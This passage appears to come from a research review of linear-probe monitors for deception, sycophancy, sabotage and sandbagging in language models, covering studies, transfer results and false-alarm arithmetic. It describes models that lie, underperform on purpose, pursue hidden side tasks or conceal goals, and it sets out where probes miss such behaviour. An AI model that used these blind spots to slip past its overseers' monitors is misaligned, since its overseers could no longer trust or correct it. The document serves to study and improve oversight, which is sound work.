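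In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Such training makes models misbehave more generally. In the activations of every resulting model, they found one direction for harmful behaviour and another for how misaligned the model rated itself, and the two were nearly at right angles. One model, trained on bad security advice, gave a harmful answer to 97% of the test questions at least once in ten tries, yet always chose the description of an aligned AI as the one that fitted it better. A probe for self-rated misalignment could easily miss such a model. However, the activation analysis is preliminary, and the angle alone is weak evidence that the model represents the two properties independently.

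### Pooling several behaviours under one label

The obvious remedy is to train one probe on examples of every unwanted behaviour, all labelled "bad". The following calculation uses invented numbers. There are k behaviours, equally common among the bad examples. Each shifts the activation by 4 standard deviations along its own direction, e₁ to e_k, and these directions are all at right angles to each other. The remaining variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, for both harmless and bad texts.

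1. Take a probe direction w of length 1. Harmless texts have an average score of 0, and texts with behaviour i have an average score of 4wᵢ, where wᵢ = w·eᵢ. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.
2. Because w has length 1, w₁² + … + w_k² can be at most 1. Once the sum reaches 1, more weight on one behaviour means less on the others.
3. The average bad activation is 4(e₁ + … + e_k)/k, so the difference of means points equally along all k directions. With its length scaled to 1, every wᵢ is 1/√k, and every behaviour shifts the score by s = 4/√k. This is the best compromise for AUROC. As wᵢ² grows, the AUROC for behaviour i rises ever more slowly, so taking weight from a neglected behaviour costs more than it gains elsewhere.
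4. The difference between a random bad score and a random harmless one has an average of s and a standard deviation of √2. It is positive with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. This probability is the AUROC.
5. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. The detection rate is then Φ(s − 2.33).

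| Behaviours pooled (k) | Shift in the score (s) | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.98 | 69% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |

More training data would not help, because the calculation already uses the ideal direction. With four behaviours, the probe misses almost two thirds of the bad texts, even though its AUROC is still 0.92.

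An average detection rate can also hide which behaviours a probe covers. With 16 behaviours, a direction that puts all its weight on four of them detects 37% of the cases of those four and 1% of the cases of the other twelve, which is no better than the false positive rate. Its average detection rate is 10%, slightly higher than the 9% for a direction that weights all 16 equally. A builder who compared the two by average detection rate would therefore choose the one that gives no weight to twelve of the behaviours.

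Pooling fails completely if two behaviours shift activations in opposite directions by the same amount. Their average activation then equals the harmless average, so the difference of means is zero.

### When directions overlap

The loss is smaller if the behaviours have something in common. Suppose that every pair of directions has a cosine of c instead of zero. The sum of the directions has length √(k(1 + (k−1)c)), and its product with each eᵢ is 1 + (k−1)c. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of each shift that the probe picks up, so the shift in the score is

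s = 4 √((1 + (k−1)c) / k)

With 16 behaviours and c = 0.5, the shift is 2.9 standard deviations instead of 1, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.98 and the detection rate from 9% to 72%. The shift stays above 4√c no matter how many behaviours there are. A pooled probe also works better when each behaviour has a strong signal. If ten perpendicular behaviours each shifted activations by 12 standard deviations, the pooled probe would still detect 93% of cases.

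*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) found a great deal of overlap between its probes, but the way it built them could explain much of it. The study trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for one category of harmful request, such as employment scams or racial hatred. At nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors.

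All 55 probes used harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary requests from another as the harmless class, so any difference in style between the datasets would appear in every probe direction. Suppose each direction consists of a shared part of length 5 and an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared part and to one another. A single direction then accounts for 96% of the combined squared length, even though the parts specific to each kind of harm have nothing in common. The shared part may be harmfulness in general or just the difference in style between the datasets, and the angles between the probe directions aren't enough to determine which.

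Results on other data suggest that the shared part is not a reliable detector of harm. Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, and tested them on HarmBench and a set of school maths problems. Accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 90% on held-out data from the original sets. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites earlier research that found different directions for different categories of risk.

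### Measured transfer from one behaviour to another

A more direct test is to train a probe on one behaviour and apply it to another. Few studies do this, and the best evidence concerns lying and sycophancy.

Ying and colleagues trained linear probes on true and false statements of several types, including facts about the world, definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They gave a language model exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked each question again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user. The matching honest case used the same question and biography, but the user favoured a different answer and the model kept its own.

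Probes trained on one type of statement worked well on the others, but on sycophantic lies their AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. If the scores followed the bell curves in the example above, an AUROC of 0.62 would mean detecting about 3% of sycophantic lies at a 1% false positive rate. Probes trained on sycophantic lies scored above 0.95 on held-out examples, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies.

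Part of the failure may come from the format, since an exam question with a biography looks very different from a single statement. But the AUROC was 0.74 in the base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Ying and colleagues conclude that this training moves sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods in activation space.

They also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For probe directions w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

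w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine can mislead because it counts components that hardly vary. For example, suppose w_A = (1, 10), w_B = (1, −10), and the two components are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, as if the probes detected opposite things, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations in their study vary in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so this problem arises in practice.

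The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because if probe B separates the test classes nearly perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate closely with B's must also separate them well. B is trained on the second behaviour, so the measure can be used to explain a failure of transfer but not to predict one before someone has collected labels for that behaviour.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested whether probes transfer between deception and sycophancy, in both directions, using five datasets for each behaviour and a small Llama model. Ordinary probes transferred unevenly. The researchers then had the model play harmful characters, such as a spin doctor and a flatterer, and harmless ones, such as a fact-checker. They found the three directions along which the characters' activations differed most and trained new probes on only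 those three coordinates. This improved many of the transfers, especially those that had been poor. But the harmful characters included both deceivers and sycophants, so the method already used information about both behaviours. The sycophancy test sets also had at most 40 examples each, which makes individual results unreliable.

Transfer can also vary from one model to the next. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to sandbag and another team tried to identify them. Deception probes gave strongly raised scores on one sandbagging model, Cedar, across many tests. On another, Oak, their scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the prompt contained the password that made it perform properly. The probes also gave many false alarms on models that the first team had trained to have harmless quirks, such as using double negatives.

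### Turning one behaviour into another

Some behaviours share a cause or consequence, and a single probe can detect that instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes only on statements that a model has reason to know are false, then used the probes to detect sabotage. They tested them on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task.

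After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the model on the answers "No." and "Yes." and subtracted one probe score from the other. If the agent had just worked on the side task, "No." was a lie, and the probe could detect the lie without any training on sabotage. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model that read the agent's actions did.

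The method still needs someone to choose the question. On the second set of tasks, which had long transcripts, general questions caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. An operator who has not thought of a behaviour may not ask a question that would lead the model to lie about it.

The method also depends on the model treating its answer as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. It behaved normally for free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model in effect does not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. In that case, there was no lie for the probe to detect, but an auditor who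 used only the free tier would have missed the hidden goal.

### More flexible classifiers need the labels too

A non-linear classifier can avoid most of the loss from pooling. In the example with 16 perpendicular behaviours, suppose a monitor scores each behaviour separately and flags a text if any score passes its threshold. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each threshold has to be 3.23 standard deviations above the harmless average, instead of the 2.33 needed for a single score. The monitor then detects 78% of the bad texts, compared with 9% for the pooled linear probe. Flagging a text on any one high score creates a bent boundary between harmless and bad texts, which a single linear probe cannot produce.

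If a seventeenth behaviour has no training examples and its direction is at right angles to the other sixteen, both monitors flag it 1% of the time, the same rate as for harmless texts. A neural network trained on the sixteen behaviours would also have no labels for the new one, so it could detect the new behaviour only if that behaviour resembled something in the training data.

Results from real models show both kinds of limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear and non-linear probes on the same data. On most of the larger models, the probes' AUROCs for detecting sabotage were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the two most flexible designs scored 0.98 and the linear one scored 0.89, so the form of the probe mattered for that model.

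For sycophantic lies, the labels mattered more. When Ying and colleagues trained one linear probe on all their kinds of falsehood together, it did well on every kind, including sycophantic lies, and roughly matched the best probes trained on a single kind. So a suitable direction existed, and the earlier probes had missed it because their training data contained no sycophantic lies. Pooling reduced performance only slightly here, presumably because some of the directions overlap and the shifts are large compared with the noise. But the joint probe was trained on every kind of falsehood in the test, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

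## Is even a single behaviour such as deception one thing?

"Deception" covers white lies, forged evidence and evasive answers that contain no false statement. A model may represent these differently, so a probe can miss some of them for the same reason that it misses sycophancy. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much a deception probe's performance depends on the kind of deception its builder had in mind.

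### Probes from pairs of instructions

They used instruction-pair probes, an Apollo Research format that Bajwa and Poesio also used. The model reads the start of a factual statement twice, once after a system prompt to act as an honest person and once after a system prompt to act as a deceptive one. They then train a logistic regression on the averaged activations to predict which prompt the model received.

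Apollo Research reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. When they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with different combinations of prompt pair, training facts, tokens and layer, and used analysis of variance to measure how much each choice mattered. For example, if one prompt pair gives AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62 at two layers and another gives 0.80 and 0.82 at the same layers, the squared distances from the overall mean of 0.71 add up to 0.0404. Replacing each score with the mean for its prompt pair, 0.61 or 0.81, gives a sum of 0.0400, so the prompt pair explains 99% of the variance and the layer explains 1%.

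| Choice | Variance explained, Gemma 2 9B | Variance explained, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. On Gemma, the researchers tried only three layers, and including very early ones would probably have raised the layer's share. But the training facts varied a lot, from simple comparisons to chains of inference, and made little difference. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than any particular content. The prompt did matter far more than the training facts, but a prompt can change more than intent. For example, it can change which answers count as following instructions.

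### Sixteen kinds of deception and ten tests

The researchers took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 book on human performance, edited by Druckman and Bjork, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a dishonest prompt for each. In the table, probes with the same letter gave similar scores.

| Kind | What the dishonest prompt asks for | Group |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | A pleasant falsehood to spare someone's feelings | A |
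| Exaggeration | Making things sound more impressive than they are | A |
| Evasion | Deflecting the question without an outright lie | A |
| Trick | Answering a related question to create a false impression | A |
| False alarm | Inventing or exaggerating problems | A |
| Forgery | Fabricating details or evidence | A |
| Bluff | Presenting a guess as certain | B |
| Concealment | Hiding the source of a claim or relevant context | B |
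| Impersonation | Appearing more expert than one is | B |
| Partial truth | Leaving out important details | B |
| Pressure dishonesty | Giving the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate | B |
| Overt lie | Stating the opposite of the truth | B |
| Backstab | Adjusting claims to what the listener wants to hear | C |
| Hoax | Claiming that made-up things are real | C |
| Pretense | Claiming knowledge or experience one lacks | C |
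| Counterfeit | Making up sources | D |

They also wrote 34 pairs that only reword the contrast between honest and dishonest, and seven control pairs about harmless behaviours such as joking and role-play.

The model itself wrote the replies in all ten test sets. Five sets come from the MASK benchmark and cover lying for an incentive, lying about known facts, doubling down on such lies, continuing a false text and writing disinformation. Three come from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025). In these, the model tries to convince a user of something false, follows an instruction to deceive, or lies to prevent harm. In the remaining two, the model deliberately underperforms on a capability test or has a reason to lie in a fictional scenario. The paper's sample counts for three of the ten sets don't add up, so it is hard to judge how precise those results are.

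For each test set, the researchers compared the probe that used the generic honest/deceptive prompts with whichever of the 16 specialised probes did best on that set. The table shows five of the ten sets and the average over all ten.

| Test set | AUROC, generic probe | AUROC, best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Doubling down on such lies | 0.565 | 0.727 |
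| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, which they chose on held-out replies from three of the sets, averaged 0.721.

The largest gain was for lies under pressure, where the pressure-dishonesty probe did best. The generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374, meaning it usually ranked the truthful replies as more deceptive than the lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so most of the gain comes from correcting the direction of the scores. An operator without labelled examples of these lies could not know that the scores needed reversing.

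Even the specialised probes detected lies far less well than the model's activations allow. When the researchers trained probes on 80% of a test set and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Those probes may have relied on quirks of each set, but the comparison shows how much performance a builder loses by describing a lie in a prompt instead of collecting examples of it.

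### Why 0.797 is an upper bound

The researchers ran all 16 specialised probes on each test set and reported the best score. Choosing the best probe this way requires the test set's labels, and it also favours probes that scored well by luck. If 16 equally good probes had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score would overstate that probe's true performance by 0.05 on average. The effect here is probably smaller, because all the probes score the same replies and so their errors are not independent.

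The comparison with the single probe is also uneven. The researchers picked the single probe using three of the ten sets, including one where the generic probe already scored 0.984, but picked the specialised probes using all ten. Picking the single probe by its average over all ten would have given it the same advantage, and the remaining gap would better measure how much deception varies.

Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they generated a new test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception by prompting the model to deceive in that way or not to, with different wording from the training prompts. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance. It beat the generic probe for 12. Its AUROC was about 0.99 for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, but many other probes also did well on those.

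This check shows that knowing the kind of deception in advance often helps. However, the deception in these sets came from an explicit instruction, as it did in the probes' training. The paper says the check confirms that the 0.797 ceiling can be reached by choosing probes in advance, but it contains no test in which someone picked a specialised probe for each of the ten original sets before seeing the results.

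In the second check, they split each original test set in half, picked the best specialised probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. Over ten random splits per set, the chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance. The rank correlation between the two halves averaged 0.69, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.74 for lies about known facts under pressure and 0.20 for doubling down on lies. So most of the differences between probes are real. But choosing the best probe this way requires labelled examples from the test set, and a builder who has those can train on them directly.

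### The Boeing spokesperson

One example from MASK suggests what the generic probe may be detecting on its worst test set. The system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if this means leaving out or downplaying information. An airline executive asks for a yes or no answer on whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to address them promptly. The model answers truthfully. The generic probe flags the answer as deceptive, but the overt-lie probe does not.

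Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe reacts when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie, while the overt-lie probe tracks whether the answer is correct. If so, the two possible answers would score as follows.

| Answer | True? | Fits the role? | Probe that detects falsehood | Probe that detects a break with the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | yes | no | no alarm | alarm |
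| No | no | yes | alarm | no alarm |

When an assistant has no such role, telling the truth also fits what it is supposed to do, so both probes would give the same result. In a test set full of spokespeople and publicists, the second probe would rank many pairs the wrong way round and could easily have an AUROC below 0.5.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B simple questions with a formatting instruction, such as answering in square brackets, and paired a correct answer that broke the instruction with a wrong one that followed it. Apollo Research's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually ranked the correct answer as the less honest one. In the study's tests with characters who hold false beliefs, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when the true answers, like the false ones, followed the character's system prompt.

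It is unclear why the overt-lie probe did better on the Boeing question. Its training text also stopped before each statement turned out true or false, so it contained no finished lies. The prompts ask the model to state the truth exactly or to state the opposite, and this wording may point the probe more towards correctness than "deceptive person" does, though a single example isn't enough to tell.

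### Many kinds or a few shared directions?

The correlations between the 16 probes' scores suggest that the probes measure fewer than 16 distinct things. Within group A, the average correlation between two probes is 0.85, so they share about 72% of their variation. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the 16 prompts pick out a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent. Within group B, the average correlation is only 0.53, or 28% of the variation, so those probes are much less interchangeable.

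The groups don't follow the meanings of the prompts closely either. The forgery prompt asks for fabricated details or evidence and the counterfeit prompt for fake sources or evidence, yet forgery is in group A and counterfeit is alone in its group. The researchers also pooled the replies from all the test sets before calculating the correlations. If two probes give higher scores to everything in MASK than to everything in another set, their scores will correlate even if they flag different replies as lies.

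Cooney and colleagues provide better evidence that lies told from different motives have something in common. They had 31 open models answer trivia questions after one of 64 prompts that gave different reasons to lie, such as pressure, role-play or a direct order. Generic instruction-pair probes had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies they let through) of 0.84. Training on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues lowered the median to 0.81. Accuracy tended to be higher on more capable models, so the weak generic results on Gemma 2 9B may be partly due to that model's capability.

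The same method did much worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing. For the gender secret, it also did poorly when the model got the secret from a prompt instead of from training. The kind of lie therefore seems to be partly responsible, since denying that you know something is quite different from naming the wrong capital city.

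The direction a probe finds also depends on whether the model was told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies from Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous ones, which the model told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with an AUROC of at most 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies.

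Telling the kinds of lie apart was much harder. Luikham trained a classifier on instructed replies to label each one as fabrication, omission or honest. On spontaneous replies, it correctly labelled 99.5% of honest replies but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A probe for omission created with instructions may therefore detect only instructed omission. Natarajan and colleagues used instructions to create all 16 of their specialised probes. However, Luikham studied one model, and a language model labelled the spontaneous replies.

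Shared and separate directions can also coexist, as Ying and colleagues showed. They trained a probe on all their kinds of truth and falsehood together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate on every kind. After removing the shared directions, they trained a probe on each kind separately, and each was accurate on its own kind but close to chance on the others. A probe trained on a single kind can therefore mix both sorts of direction, and its accuracy on that kind doesn't indicate the proportions.

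### Lies that differ in what they are about

Liars' Bench varies both the model's reason for lying and the subject of the lie, which may be the world, the model itself or something in its context. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression probes on Mistral Small 3.1, at one fifth and two thirds of the model's depth.

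| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a biosecurity or cybersecurity question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the probe almost always ranked the lies as more honest than the truthful replies. The original benchmark paper reported a similar result for one probe on Llama 3.3 70B (0.12). Moustafa and colleagues suggest that these lies are entangled with the model's safety training. That seems plausible, because a model that falsely claims not to know how to make a weapon behaves much as it does when it properly refuses to help.

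A probe trained on the right labels could detect the deception from the models' activations. The researchers asked each model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained a separate probe for each part of the benchmark on the activations after that question. The AUROCs were 1.00 for the first two rows and 0.94–0.95 for the last.

Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, on all three together, and without DolusChat. The mixture of all three was not the best choice for any part of the benchmark at either depth. The joint training by Ying and colleagues worked better, probably because it covered every kind of falsehood in the test, while DolusChat has no examples like denials of hazardous knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Some of the benchmark's labels may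 also be wrong, since Cooney and colleagues found unreliable ones in the harm-related part.

### Looking for the part that carries over

If a probe combines directions that work for many kinds of deception with directions that work for only one, removing the narrower directions should help it transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play scenarios where a character can lie, and tested them on three other sets. In the first, an AI trader reports on a trade that may have used inside information. In the second, the trader is asked to confirm that it used none. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

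They described each activation by its position along 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. To find out which components carry over to a new kind of deception, they started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on that kind. They fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data and used labels from the new kind only to choose components. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

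| Test set | Probe on full activations | Components chosen with labels | Components chosen by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a trade | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The probe on full activations already scored 0.874 on the confirmation question, which left little room for improvement. The second column is an upper bound, because the search needs labelled examples of the deception, and the probe is supposed to catch that deception without any.

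The method in the last column does not use those labels. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 twice. One of the 19 contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which could apply to many kinds of lie. Using the 19 components closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for trade reports and 25% for underperformance.

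The selected components overlap little. In the searches that used all the labels, no component appeared for all three test sets, and the two insider-trading sets had none in common. This gives no support to the idea that a single small set of components serves every kind of deception. It also doesn't prove that the underlying signals are separate, because different sets of components may work about equally well. The results come from one model and one training set.

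### What "one behaviour" can mean

Someone who labels replies as deceptive has to decide whether a deceptive reply must contradict something and, if so, what. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues count it as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the context where it speaks, so a model that sincerely takes on a character's beliefs isn't lying. A third option, closer to everyday usage, is to label any attempt to mislead as deceptive. These definitions disagree even about simple cases.

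| Reply | Contradicts the ordinary assistant | Contradicts the model's belief at that moment | Attempts to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a flat-earther at the user's request, the model writes that the Earth is flat | yes | perhaps not | no |
| Asked for a wrong answer in a quiz, the model names Lyon as the capital of France | yes | yes | no |
| As a spokesperson, the model praises Boeing's safety record and leaves out the software problem | no | no | yes |

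These definitions are all valid, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to protect users from false health advice has reason to flag it even when the model is playing a character. An investigator who wants to know if a model is hiding a goal needs to know what the model itself believes, which is much harder to establish. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models that researchers had trained to conceal something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

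After choosing a definition, the builder can test whether a probe can treat deception as one behaviour. The builder leaves out one kind of deception at a time, trains the probe on the rest, and measures the detection rate on the omitted kind at the threshold planned for use. If the probe detects most of those cases, the kinds have enough in common for that probe. If it detects most of them only after training on examples of the omitted kind, one probe can still cover all the kinds, provided someone has thought to collect examples of each.

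## What does it cost to watch many behaviours with one probe each?

If one deception probe misses some kinds of lie, a developer can train another probe for each kind, and then more for sabotage, sycophancy and every sort of misuse. Running a hundred probes takes very little computation. The larger burdens are labelling examples, handling false alarms and maintaining the probes, and they are easy to underestimate because researchers usually test one probe at a time.

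### Computation

Activations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have 8,192 components, so a linear probe on them takes 8,192 multiplications per token. A hundred such probes take about 0.8 million. The model takes about 70 billion, roughly one for each parameter, so the hundred probes add about 0.001% to the model's computation.

Copying activations out of the model also takes little time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Copying added no detectable delay when the model processed one text at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it processed eight at once.

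Watching many behaviours takes substantial computation only if a language model has to check the probes' alarms. In Anthropic's month-long trial, a single weapons probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. Twenty probes that each passed on 5.5% independently would together pass on 68%, so screening with probes first would save little computation.

### Labels and tests

Each new behaviour needs its own positive examples and usually its own near misses, such as legitimate malware analysis for a misuse probe or rude honesty for a deception probe. Testing a probe can take many more positive examples than training it. A detection rate of 80% measured on 100 positive examples has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 examples.

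Each behaviour also needs more than one test set, because detection rates vary so much between kinds of text. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on five kinds of attack, from short requests to stories. Testing 20 behaviours this broadly, with 100 cases of each kind, would require 10,000 confirmed positives.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose that k probes each raise a false alarm on a share p of harmless cases. If the alarms are independent, a harmless case gets past all the probes with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share that raises at least one alarm is

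1 − (1 − p)^k

If k probes each wrongly flag a fraction p of harmless cases, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one probe flags a given harmless case is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 20 probes at 1% each, this is about 18%. If the errors aren't independent, the combined rate can be anywhere between p and kp (or 100%, whichever is smaller). It equals p if all the probes flag the same harmless cases, and kp if no two probes flag the same one.

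| Probes, at 1% each | All flag the same cases | Independent | No two flag the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

With 5 or 20 probes, if false alarms are independent, the share of texts wrongly flagged is already close to the worst case. Real probes often wrongly flag fewer texts because their false alarms overlap. Shah and colleagues trained 55 harm probes that pointed in nearly the same direction at most layers, so many of their false alarms would probably fall on the same texts. But this overlap also suggests that the probes detect much the same thing, in which case most of them add little.

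Long tasks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Gao applies the same formula to the steps within one task, where a false positive rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps. If twenty probes each have a 1% false positive rate and are checked at ten steps, there are 200 chances for a false alarm, and 87% of harmless tasks would raise at least one.

Keeping each probe's false alarm rate low doesn't guarantee a low rate for all the probes combined. *ReAP* (2026) describes a failure monitor that raises an alarm when either of its two parts does. The paper sets the two thresholds separately, so it also measures the combined false alarm rate on held-out runs.

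### Dividing the alarm budget

An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless cases can divide that 1% among the probes. If the probes' individual false-alarm rates add up to 1%, the combined rate cannot exceed 1%, however the alarms are correlated. This rule is called the union bound, and *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) uses it to watch several signs of a model's deterioration at once.

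If 16 probes equally share a total false-positive rate of 1%, each may flag 0.0625% of harmless cases. In the earlier bell-curve example, where each behaviour raises its own probe's score by 4 standard deviations, this lowers detection from 95% to 78%. Detection falls much more when the signal is weaker, as the table shows for the same total.

| Number of probes | Detection, signal of 4 (AUROC 0.998) | Signal of 3 (AUROC 0.98) | Signal of 2 (AUROC 0.92) |
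|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 37% |
| 4 | 88% | 58% | 21% |
| 16 | 78% | 41% | 11% |
| 100 | 61% | 24% | 4% |

A signal of 4 is optimistic for difficult texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the same bell-curve model to convert AUROCs into signals. Its probes had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. On four base models, their AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931, which correspond to signals of 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations. By this model, a bank of 16 such probes with a total budget of 1% would miss almost nine in ten harmful requests.

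The probes don't need equal shares of the false alarm budget. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) proves that false alarms stay within the total budget for any weights that add up to one. Its tests look for changes in a stream of data, but the argument is again the union bound, which also applies to probes. Suppose the operator gives half of the 1% to a sabotage probe and divides the rest among the other fifteen. With signals of 4, detection of sabotage rises from 78% to 92%, and detection of each other behaviour falls from 78% to 72%. This is a good trade-off if sabotage is much more dangerous than the other behaviours.

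### When the behaviour is rare

Even a false positive rate of 1% produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a million conversations include 100 cases of sabotage, each behaviour has a signal of 4, and the other 15 behaviours on the list never occur.

| Monitor | Sabotage cases caught | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage probe alone, at 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
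| 16 probes at 1% each | 95 | 148,500 | 1 in 1,564 |
| 16 probes at 1% in total | 78 | 10,000 | 1 in 129 |
| 16 probes at 0.01% in total | 36 | 100 | 1 in 4 |

The false alarms in the second row come mostly from probes for behaviours that never happen. If all 16 behaviours were as common as sabotage, the other probes would also raise true alarms, and the share of alarms that are true would be about the same as for the sabotage probe alone. How much a long list lowers that share therefore depends on how many of the listed behaviours actually occur, which the operator usually doesn't know.

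*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends judging detectors by the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, because this is often what matters to the people who handle the alarms. This rate is 99% in the first row of the table and about 74% in the last. Human reviewers can tolerate 74%, but the monitor then misses 64 of the 100 cases.

### High AUROC, few detections

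Gao tested monitors in four settings where an operator has to fix a threshold in advance and stay within a budget. In the first, the monitors had to recognise high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' data. In the second, they had to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request.

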